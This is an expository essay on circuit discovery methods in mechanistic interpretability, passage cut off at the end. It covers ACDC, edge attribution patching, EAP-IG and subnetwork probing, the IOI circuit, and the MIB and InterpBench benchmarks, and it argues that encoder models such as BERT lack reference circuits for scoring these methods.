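# The lack of ground-truth benchmarks for circuit discovery in encoder models

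## Circuit discovery, encoders, and what it takes to score a method

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out which algorithm a trained neural network has learned. A circuit discovery method takes a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and one narrow task that the model does well, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. It then searches the model's internal parts for a circuit, the small subset that carries out the task.

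Transformers come in two main forms. In a decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, which suits the model to writing from left to right. In an encoder, such as BERT, each position can also draw on later ones. Encoders attract less attention than chatbots but do much of the world's searching and sorting of text. When *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an updated encoder, over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were encoders for retrieval.

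Researchers developed and tested most circuit discovery methods on decoders. A proper test requires a model whose circuit is already known, and few such encoders exist.

### The model as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which its layers then update. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between positions, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that transforms each position separately. Every head and MLP takes its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. At the end, the model converts this total into logits, one raw score for each possible output token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

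Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) therefore represent the model as a computational graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output, with an edge from each node to every later node. A circuit is a subgraph that connects input to output and carries out the task, ideally the smallest one that does.

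Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers of 12 heads. The count depends on how finely the model is divided. They treat each head's three inputs (the query, key and value, which determine the positions a head draws on and what it copies from them) as separate destinations. With a single input per head, the model has 11,611 edges.

The search also needs a task that yields a number. Hanna and colleagues build theirs from pairs of nearly identical inputs. "The keys on the cabinet" calls for the verb *are*, while the counterfactual input, "The key on the cabinet", calls for *is*. The readout, the number computed from the model's output, is the probability of one verb minus that of the other. A model runs many mechanisms on any sentence, including some that detect that the text is English or that a verb is due. Changing only whether the noun is singular or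 plural leaves those mechanisms in the same state on both inputs, so any difference in the readout comes from agreement alone. A different counterfactual would isolate a different mechanism, which is why Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Good pairs are easy to write for sentences built from a template but, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, much harder to write for natural text.

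### Ablation and patching

To learn whether a component matters, researchers disable it, which is called ablation, and look at the readout. What they put in the component's place can affect the result, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the options. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside the model, so later layers may receive an input unlike anything in training, and the model's output can break down even if the component was irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on another input, normally the counterfactual one. Means and resampled values stay closer to what the model ordinarily produces, but they remove only the information that varies between inputs, so if all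 the test sentences share a template, the component's information about that template remains.

Resample ablation is most often called activation patching, although some authors use that term for any overwriting of activations. It is also called interchange intervention, a narrower term for swapping in activations from another input.

A researcher can patch nodes or edges. Overwriting a node's output changes what every later node receives. Overwriting an edge changes the output of head A only on its way to head B and leaves it alone everywhere else. Hanna and colleagues write this as a sum. Let z(u) be the output of node u in the current run and z′(u) its output on the counterfactual input. Node v then receives

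Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ], summed over all earlier nodes u,

where i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every i at 1 this is the untouched model. With every i at 0 the model behaves as if it had received the counterfactual input in the first place.

Testing edges one at a time misses redundant components. If two heads both supply the answer and either is sufficient, ablating one doesn't change the readout, so a researcher who tests each against the intact model will discard both.

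### How four methods choose edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which prunes the graph edge by edge, working back from the output node towards the input. At each node, ACDC patches the incoming edges in turn and measures how much each patch increases the KL divergence of the output distribution from the full model's. KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the increase is less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, so a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Each test runs on the graph left by earlier deletions, so if two heads are interchangeable, ACDC should keep whichever it tests last. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing affected the result in one of their cases. ACDC needs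 one forward pass of the model per edge, which means tens of thousands of passes for GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those passes with an estimate. For each edge, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the difference between the counterfactual and the original activation and multiply it by the gradient of the loss, that is, by the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes:

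score = (z′ − z) · ∇L.

EAP scores every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations, which it often does not. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found a fairly weak correlation between EAP scores and the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27), and EAP overstated the effects by about a factor of two. EAP also fails if the loss is KL divergence, because KL divergence is at its minimum before anything is patched, so its gradient and all the scores are zero.

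Hanna and colleagues designed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to handle flat spots of this kind. EAP uses one gradient, taken at the original input, while EAP-IG averages the gradients at m points on the straight line between the embeddings of the counterfactual input and those of the original. An edge that matters will usually have a non-zero gradient somewhere along that line, so KL divergence becomes usable as a loss. Hanna and colleagues settled on m = 5, which in theory makes the method five times as slow as EAP but still much faster than ACDC. They also replaced the top-k rule with a greedy search and pruned any node left without an incoming or an outgoing edge, since such a node cannot carry information from input to output.

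Unlike the other methods, Subnetwork Probing was first developed on an encoder. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced it in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* to locate linguistic knowledge in BERT. They gave each weight, or group of weights, a mask value between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and trained the masks by gradient descent on a labelled task such as part-of-speech tagging. A penalty on the expected share of masks that stay on pushed most of them to zero. Conmy and colleagues later adapted the method to circuit discovery. They removed the classifier that Cao and colleagues had trained on top, replaced the labelled objective with KL divergence from the full model's output, and used each mask to blend a component's original and counterfactual activations instead of scaling weights towards zero. Their masks apply to nodes, so an edge counts as found when both of its nodes are kept.

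Cao and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with a BERT whose encoder weights they had reset at random. On dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which), the masked network scored 86.9 in ordinary BERT and 54.3 in the reset one. The masks evidently pick up something BERT learned in pretraining. But without a known circuit to compare against, the experiment could not show whether they pick out the right components, so it does not amount to a test of circuit discovery on encoders.

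### Scoring a method against a known circuit

Suppose somebody does know the circuit. Take a transformer with two layers, each with four heads followed by one MLP, and give each head a single input. The edges are easiest to count by where they arrive:

| Destination | Nodes that feed it | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads, first layer | input | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| MLP, first layer | input, 4 heads | 5 |
| 4 heads, second layer | input, 4 heads, 1 MLP | 4 × 6 = 24 |
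| MLP, second layer | input, 8 heads, 1 MLP | 10 |
| Output | input, 8 heads, 2 MLPs | 11 |
| Total | | 54 |

Suppose six of the 54 edges are true and a method returns ten edges, five of them true. Its true-positive rate, the share of true edges that it found, is 5/6, or about 0.83. Its false-positive rate, the share of the other 48 edges that it wrongly included, is 5/48, or about 0.10. That is a decent result, but plain accuracy doesn't distinguish this method from one that returns no edges. The first misses one edge and wrongly includes five, the second misses all six true edges, and both therefore get 48 of 54 right, or 89%.

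Conmy and colleagues therefore treat circuit discovery as a classification of edges and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the method's threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. Returning no edges earns no credit, because it corresponds to the corner of the plot where both rates are zero. Joining the single result above to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.86. Conmy and colleagues join points with steps instead, which is more pessimistic and gives 0.75 for the same result. AUROC figures from different papers may therefore differ only because the papers join the points differently.

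In a large graph, a high AUROC can also hide many false positives. If a circuit in GPT-2 small has 100 edges and a method, at some threshold, finds all of them with a false-positive rate of 1%, the curve looks nearly perfect. But 1% of the remaining 32,391 edges is 324, so about three-quarters of the edges the method returned are wrong. Precision, the share of returned edges that are true (5/10 in the small example), shows this, and an AUROC on a full-size model means little without it.

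### What changes in an encoder

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose the size of BERT-base to match OpenAI's first GPT. They describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention mask, which determines the positions a head may draw on. BERT's heads can draw on positions to the right of the current one, which GPT's mask blocks.

The training task therefore has to change. A decoder learns by predicting the next token, which would teach an encoder nothing because its input already contains that token. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to restore them from the context on both sides. They replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token, so that the model would not come to depend on a token that never appears in later use. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the last 10% unchanged.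 For ModernBERT, the share of picked tokens rose to 30%.

Encoders also produce output in more than one place, which affects the readout. At a mask token, the model gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so a logit difference works as it does in a decoder. But the evidence may come after the mask. In "The MASK on the cabinet are old", the word that decides between *key* and *keys* is four positions after the mask, so the circuit has to carry information from right to left, which no decoder circuit does.

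For classification, an encoder such as BERT uses the final vector at the CLS token, a marker at the start of every input. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence until the model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, so a circuit with its readout at CLS is specific to one fine-tuned model and may not carry over to the original pretrained BERT.

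Retrieval models output a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole text, often the average over all positions. A search system compares the vectors of a query and a document, typically by cosine similarity. The readout therefore involves a second text, and there is no pair of candidate answers whose logits could be subtracted. KL divergence doesn't apply either, because the embedding is not a probability distribution. The squared distance between embeddings could be used instead, as Conmy and colleagues did with the outputs of two small models for which KL divergence made no sense.

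Removing the causal mask does not change the graph. The mask acts on positions inside each attention head, whereas the graph's nodes are whole heads and MLPs, and its edges run from earlier components to later ones. The two-layer model above has 54 edges with or without a causal mask. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, so counted the same way it also has 32,491 edges. ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and the adapted form of Subnetwork Probing require only a graph, pairs of inputs and a readout, so they run on an encoder without modification.

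Removing the causal mask adds links to the graph only if the graph has a separate node for each token position. In a text of n tokens, a decoder head has n(n+1)/2 links between positions, including each position's link to itself, while an encoder head has n². That is 55 against 100 for ten tokens, and 131,328 against 262,144 for 512 tokens, the longest input BERT accepts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores such links in decoders by estimating the effect of patching a head's query, key or value at a single position. On an encoder, it would have up to twice as many links to score. ModernBERT has fewer on long texts, because only every third layer attends to the whole text and the others use a sliding window of 128 tokens, but the window makes no difference for a ten-token test sentence.

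Normalisation also complicates edge-level circuit discovery in the original BERT, independently of the mask. A graph that connects every node to every later node relies on each node's input being a plain sum of earlier outputs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) specifies that this holds for transformers that normalise (rescale) the stream on the way into each component. BERT instead rescales the stream after every addition, so an early head's contribution reaches a late head through a series of rescalings. An edge-level study of BERT therefore needs a convention for handling these rescalings, such as holding the scale factors at their original values. ModernBERT avoids the problem because it normalises before each component, as GPT-2 does.

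A method may run on encoders without working well on them. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) collects thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library and classes six as stable, based on tests on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, all of which are decoders. Scores from decoders don't show whether EAP's linear estimate is more or less accurate in a model where information reaches the readout from both sides.

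### Where a right answer comes from

Methods are scored against a reference circuit, which is treated as correct and can come from three sources. First, researchers can find it by hand through long series of patching experiments, as they did for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small (deciding which of two people in a sentence receives something). A circuit found by hand is still an inference about the model. Conmy and colleagues, who scored ACDC against several, caution that these circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss more important ones.

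Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by building the circuit into the model. They can write out an algorithm and have a compiler such as Tracr turn it into transformer weights, or they can train a model under constraints that force it to use a chosen circuit, as with the models in the InterpBench collection. Either way, the result is a ground-truth circuit, because they know it from how the model was made and don't have to infer it afterwards. It is also a planted circuit, because someone put it there on purpose.

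An encoder that someone trained on ordinary text, for ordinary use, has no planted circuit, and unless somebody has done the work by hand it has no reference circuit of any kind. The usual substitute is faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues keep the circuit's edges, patch all the others with counterfactual activations, and compute

(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the readout of the circuit, b that of the full model on the original input and b′ that of the full model on the counterfactual input. If the full model gives 4 on the original and −4 on the counterfactual, and the circuit gives 3, its faithfulness is 7/8, or 0.875. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that hold 1 to 2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

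Researchers can compute faithfulness for BERT without a reference circuit, but it measures only behaviour. A subgraph can score well even if some of its edges contribute nothing. If the model has redundant routes to the answer, two subgraphs with few edges in common can score equally well.

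## Scoring methods on trained decoders: hand-found circuits and faithfulness

Nearly all tests of circuit discovery methods on ordinarily trained models use decoders, and many use the same circuit in GPT-2 small.

### The indirect-object identification circuit

The indirect-object identification (IOI) task is to complete a sentence with the name of the person who is not the subject of its last clause. For example, the next word after "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" should be *Anna*. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the model ranked the correct name above the subject's 99.3% of the time, though it gave the correct name an average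 probability of only 49%.

One can solve the task by listing the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a class of attention heads for each step.

1. At the second *Tom*, duplicate-token heads attend back to the first *Tom*. They write a signal that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before.
2. At the last word, *to*, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second *Tom* and pick up that signal. They write it into the queries of later heads, which turns those heads' attention away from both *Toms*.
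3. Also at the last word, name-mover heads attend to the names earlier in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output. With *Tom* inhibited, that is mostly *Anna*.

Four other classes complete the circuit. Previous-token heads and induction heads also detect the repetition, but indirectly, through the word that follows the first *Tom*. Negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name-mover heads do little until the regular name movers are ablated, then take over the copying. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads and 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

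Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along its direct paths to chosen later components, and recomputed everything after that. Patching each head's direct path to the logits identified three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), whose replacement sharply cut the logit difference, and two, 10.7 and 11.10, whose replacement raised it. The first three, called name movers, placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When fed any name, they put that name among their five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads.

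This is much stronger evidence than a list of heads that matter, because it includes a tested account of what each class does. But it has a large gap, because Wang and colleagues always ran their circuit of 26 heads with all twelve MLPs intact. Early tests showed that the model could still do the task after losing any one MLP beyond the first layer, but not after losing all of them. The later MLPs evidently contribute something together that the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete (containing every node the model uses) and minimal (containing no others), and report that it fails the hardest of these tests.

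Two smaller circuits often appear alongside IOI. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The siege lasted from 1638 to 16" and should continue with a number above 38. The readout is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. In the counterfactual sentences, the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is valid. According to Conmy and colleagues' summary of the original study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, attention heads pick up the starting year and late MLPs carry out the comparison. The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. The model reads the first line of a Python function and a half-written description of its arguments, and must name the next argument.

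### Rediscovering the circuits automatically

Conmy and colleagues used these three circuits and two from compiled models as reference circuits for ACDC. They computed AUROC for ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP (head importance score for pruning), which ranks heads by a gradient-based score and keeps the top k. ACDC had the highest AUROC on IOI, on greater-than and on one of the compiled models. In one greater-than run, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit (perfect precision) and covered all five of its component types, but ACDC could still have missed many of the circuit's other edges.

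The scores depended heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found all three methods very sensitive to the counterfactual inputs. ACDC did well on docstring when it optimised the task's own metric instead of KL divergence, but the same switch made it do worse on IOI. Researchers can pick the setting that recovers a circuit only if they already have a reference circuit to compare against.

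The hand-found circuits also did not separate the methods clearly. Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC the best overall, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, read the same results as showing no significant difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. On INTERPBENCH's own models, which have planted circuits, ACDC was clearly ahead. The earlier comparison used only five reference circuits, and errors in them would make differences between the methods even harder to detect. The inventors of EAP-IG drew a related conclusion and argued in their paper's subtitle for "going beyond circuit overlap".

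### Does the IOI circuit deserve to be the right answer?

Gupta and colleagues directly tested the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing the output of one node at a time with that node's output on another sentence. They did this on 10,000 IOI sentences and recorded how often the model's answer was then wrong. If the hand-found circuit is right, this error rate should be high for nodes inside it and close to zero for nodes outside it.

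| Nodes of GPT-2 small | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the IOI circuit | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Outside it | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The circuit's nodes have about three times the mean effect of the other nodes, but the two groups overlap. A quarter of the circuit's nodes score no higher than 0.008, the median for nodes outside the circuit. By contrast, in the small IOI model that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the median circuit node scored 0.99 and no node outside the circuit scored above 0.001.

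The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-found circuit. The score counts every wrong answer, including those the intact model would have given. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of sentences by Wang and colleagues' count, so if the sentences used here are about as hard, a head that did nothing would score around 0.007. The nodes outside the circuit score almost exactly that, so most of them may have no real effect. Ablating one node at a time also hides redundancy, which Gupta and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the low scores, and this circuit is known to have backup heads.

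Neither point explains the MLP in the first layer. Replacing its output made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time, far more than any head did. Gupta and colleagues left it out of their averages because Wang and colleagues had not studied it, and the reference circuit used to score ACDC does not include it either. The first MLP processes every token before any later layer reads it, so replacing its output probably gives those layers the names from the wrong sentence, and a great many other tasks would fail in the same way. The MLP therefore belongs in the circuit if a circuit is defined as everything the task needs, but not if it is defined as only what is specific to IOI. Under the first definition, scoring against the reference circuit may penalize a discovery method for correctly including the MLP.

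The IOI circuit is good evidence only about the heads at its centre. A method that misses the name movers has probably failed, but one that returns an edge outside the circuit may have made a mistake or may have found something that Wang and colleagues missed. AUROC counts the edge as an error in either case.

The IOI circuit is also now so well known that it is less useful for testing language-model agents that do interpretability research, since an agent that can recite the published answer doesn't need to examine the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, with classes of heads and index numbers, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

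### What faithfulness measures

A faithfulness score needs no reference circuit, but it depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders warn.

The IOI circuit shows how the choice of ablation can affect a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three different names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice, since that is true of every such sentence. A circuit without its duplicate-token heads might then have looked adequate, because the ablated heads would have kept supplying part of the missing signal. The choice of counterfactual matters too. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the replacement sentence swaps in a random name, the model only has to rank the right name above a random one, which is not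 the same as identifying who received the book.

Models with planted circuits allow a cleaner check, because a correct circuit should score well whichever way the rest of the model is ablated. Gupta and colleagues ablated every node outside the true circuit in 16 such models. On a task that reverses most words in a sequence, accuracy was 0.837 with mean ablation and 0.548 with zero ablation. On a task that abbreviates words, zero ablation gave the higher accuracy, 0.891 compared with 0.741 for mean ablation. On a task that computes the running fraction of x's in a string, the correct circuit scored 0.0 with mean ablation when outputs had to be within 0.05 of the original to count as correct. Widening the tolerance to 0.25 raised the score to 0.841.

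Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to ablating many nodes at once, which pushes the model's activations into ranges that never occur in normal use. They also concede that the planted circuits may not be perfectly clean, since zero ablation shows effects outside them that other kinds of ablation don't. Even so, a low faithfulness score is weak evidence against a circuit unless the result holds under a different kind of ablation. A high score is also limited evidence for a circuit because, as described earlier, redundant routes and useless extra edges don't lower it.

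What counts as a good score also depends on the goal. Suppose a method finds the whole IOI circuit except the negative name movers. Leaving them out raises the logit difference, so the partial circuit scores higher than the full model on that measure. This is a success if the goal is to find the components that help with the task, but the circuit is incomplete if the goal is to explain what the model does.

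### MIB: faithfulness at every size

Mueller and colleagues designed the circuit track of their benchmark, MIB, around this ambiguity. It has four tasks:

- IOI;
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt itself states the colour;
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenging version.

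Each input comes with fixed counterfactuals, so everyone solves the same problem. In the circuit track, the counterfactual for IOI replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name, so the prompt has no right answer.

Four of the models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. The fifth appears to be a six-layer transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained, following InterpBench, to implement a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The first four are decoders, and the fifth almost certainly is too, since it has to continue a sentence with the missing name. Mueller and colleagues say the benchmark covers only large language models and suggest adding other modalities, but they do not mention encoders. Not every model is tested on every task. A circuit would mean little for a task that the model can't do, and GPT-2 small answers 92% of IOI items correctly but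 only 6% of the colour questions.

MIB keeps the faithfulness ratio of the previous section, written here for a circuit C in a full model N:

f(C) = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ],

where m is the difference between the logits of the original and the counterfactual answer, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A single circuit's score depends on how many edges the researcher allowed, so Mueller and colleagues ask each method for a series of circuits C_k, where k is the share of the model's edges, and integrate over k:

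CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. It has no upper limit, because f exceeds 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the full model in either direction, and its best value is 0. For both metrics, f is measured at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the points are joined with straight lines.

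If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, f stays at 0 up to k = 0.5 and then rises to 1 at k = 1. The area under the curve between those two points is half of 0.5, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. Random rankings get exactly these scores on GPT-2 small.

A weakness of CMD is that its integral gives every percentage point of circuit size equal weight, even though half of that range covers circuits with more than half of the model's edges, which nobody would study. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 1% of the edges and work perfectly from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.014. That is close to the best scores in the benchmark, yet the method finds no working circuits at the small end of the range where Hanna and colleagues look for them. CMD can therefore distinguish good methods from bad ones, but it is much less useful for comparing methods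 that all score below 0.05.

### What MIB found

In the table, edge activation patching replaces each edge in turn and measures the true effect. EAP replaces activations either with those from the counterfactual input or with means. EAP-IG-inputs is the EAP-IG of the previous section, and EAP-IG-activations is a slower variant that interpolates separately at each layer. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, without any intervention. Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over the edges. The AUROC column is for the small model with the planted IOI circuit, and the other columns are for the IOI task in trained models.

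| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP, means | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 |
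| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Averaged over all tasks and models, EAP-IG-inputs scored best on both faithfulness metrics, with EAP-IG-activations and uniform gradient sampling close behind on CMD. Methods that choose whole nodes did badly because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges as part of the circuit, so their circuits can't be small. Edge activation patching measures exactly the effects that EAP estimates. It scored best on GPT-2 but, surprisingly, fell far behind on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this slow method was run on too few examples. They also note that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

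The AUROC column ranks the methods differently from the other columns. Information flow routes matches EAP-IG-inputs at recovering the planted circuit (0.71 each), yet its CMD on GPT-2 is 14 times as large. EAP with means recovers the planted circuit slightly better than EAP with counterfactuals, yet scores far worse on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues offer a worrying explanation: MIB evaluates every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favors methods that search with the same kind of ablation. Edge activation patching, the best method on GPT-2 by both faithfulness measures, does worse than chance on the planted circuit.

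The disagreement is only limited evidence. The planted circuit is a single small model, and its weights differ from those of GPT-2. Random rankings also scored 0.44 on it where 0.5 is expected, so gaps of a few hundredths may be noise. But the planted circuit is the only column with a known correct answer, and the other columns do not predict its scores well.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition attached to a workshop on analysing language models, opened MIB to outside teams. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges have positive EAP-IG scores on one sample of inputs and negative scores on another. They resampled the data, dropped edges with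 unstable signs, and chose among the rest by integer linear programming. Brunello and colleagues scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges.

Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable, but their size depends on the baseline. Their tables compare entries scored on MIB's private test data with baseline figures that match the public test results in Mueller and colleagues. Against the baselines for the private data, which Mueller and colleagues also published, the averaging method raised CPR on IOI from 2.39 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.73 to 1.88 for Qwen-2.5. The method that filters unstable edges raised it from 2.04 to 2.39 for Llama-3.1 but left it at 1.89 for GPT-2. On the colour questions for Llama, that method did much worse than plain EAP-IG-inputs, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. The path method did very well on GPT-2 but was not far above random on Qwen-2.5.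 No entry has a score for the model with the planted circuit, so all the improvement is in faithfulness, and it is still unknown whether any of these methods recovers a known circuit better than its predecessors.

### Same circuit, different task

We might still learn little about a task from a faithful circuit. If a model needs certain components for everything it does, those components will appear in every circuit, and every circuit will fail without them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this across six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, colour questions like those in MIB, and both versions of ARC. They used five decoders: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

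For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs by keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit back layer by layer. The task's circuit contained the nodes found in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. They ran everything twice, once with heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons.

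When the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, circuits varied little from one input to another. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each individual circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. Even the nodes present in all 1,000 circuits made up an average of 38.5% of each circuit under EAP-IG. When the nodes were neurons, the medians fell to 3.9% and 4.5%, so the circuits for two inputs from the same task shared very few neurons.

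To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 new inputs. They compared the loss from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under RelP, so removing the "addition circuit" hurt accuracy on addition hardly more than removing the "IOI circuit" did. Neuron circuits were far more specific, but they change so much with the input that it is hard to call any one of them the circuit for the task.

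The overlap figures are a stronger reason not to use a discovered circuit as a reference, because circuits from this pipeline evidently depend more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 (1 means the sets are identical, 0 that they share nothing), while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task and model averaged only 0.23.

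Some of this follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes (208 heads and 26 MLP blocks), so each individual circuit has room for about 23. EAP-IG filled the circuits of the two Gemma models almost entirely with MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%). Two sets of 23 drawn from the same 26 blocks must share at least 20, whatever the tasks. The high consistency and low specificity of those circuits are therefore close to guaranteed, and a search for a much smaller circuit, or for edges, might give different results. The ablation method is a less likely cause, since Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

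Their results fit what happened with the first MLP in the IOI test. General-purpose MLPs dominate when a method can choose them, and the hand-found circuit avoids the problem by leaving MLPs out. Including them raises a circuit's faithfulness score even though they aren't specific to the task. A test against other tasks, like this one, is needed to show that a circuit is specific to IOI.

Consistency is also a limited measure of circuit quality. The circuit for Boolean logic recurred across inputs, but removing it did little more harm than removing a random set of nodes of the same size and type. In a separate run on the training history of another decoder, OLMo-2-1B, circuits were most consistent within the first 32 billion tokens and became less so as training continued, although a settled circuit might be expected to emerge late.

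### What relies on predicting the next token

The layout of the IOI circuit follows from the causal mask. The first *Tom* cannot attend to the second, so of the two positions, only the second can carry the information that the name is repeated. The model makes its prediction at the last position, so everything relevant has to reach it. In an encoder, either *Tom* could carry that information, and the model would make its prediction at a mask token, which could be in the middle of the sentence. The list of heads would not transfer to another model anyway, but because of these differences, the order of the steps doesn't predict what BERT would do either.

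The data are also designed for next-token prediction. MIB's prompts all stop just before the answer, and Mueller and colleagues checked that each name in the IOI set is a single token in all of their models. Li and Subramani count an answer as correct if it is the model's most probable next token. To use any of these tasks with an encoder, researchers would need to write new prompts with a mask token and check that the encoder can do the task.

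Computing AUROC requires only a reference circuit and a ranking of edges. CPR and CMD can be computed with any readout m whose value differs between the intact model and the fully ablated one, including a logit difference at a mask token.

Embedding models are a partial exception. Suppose the readout is the distance d between the circuit's embedding and the full model's, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The full model's distance from itself is zero, which reduces the formula for faithfulness to

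f(C) = 1 − d(C) / d(∅).

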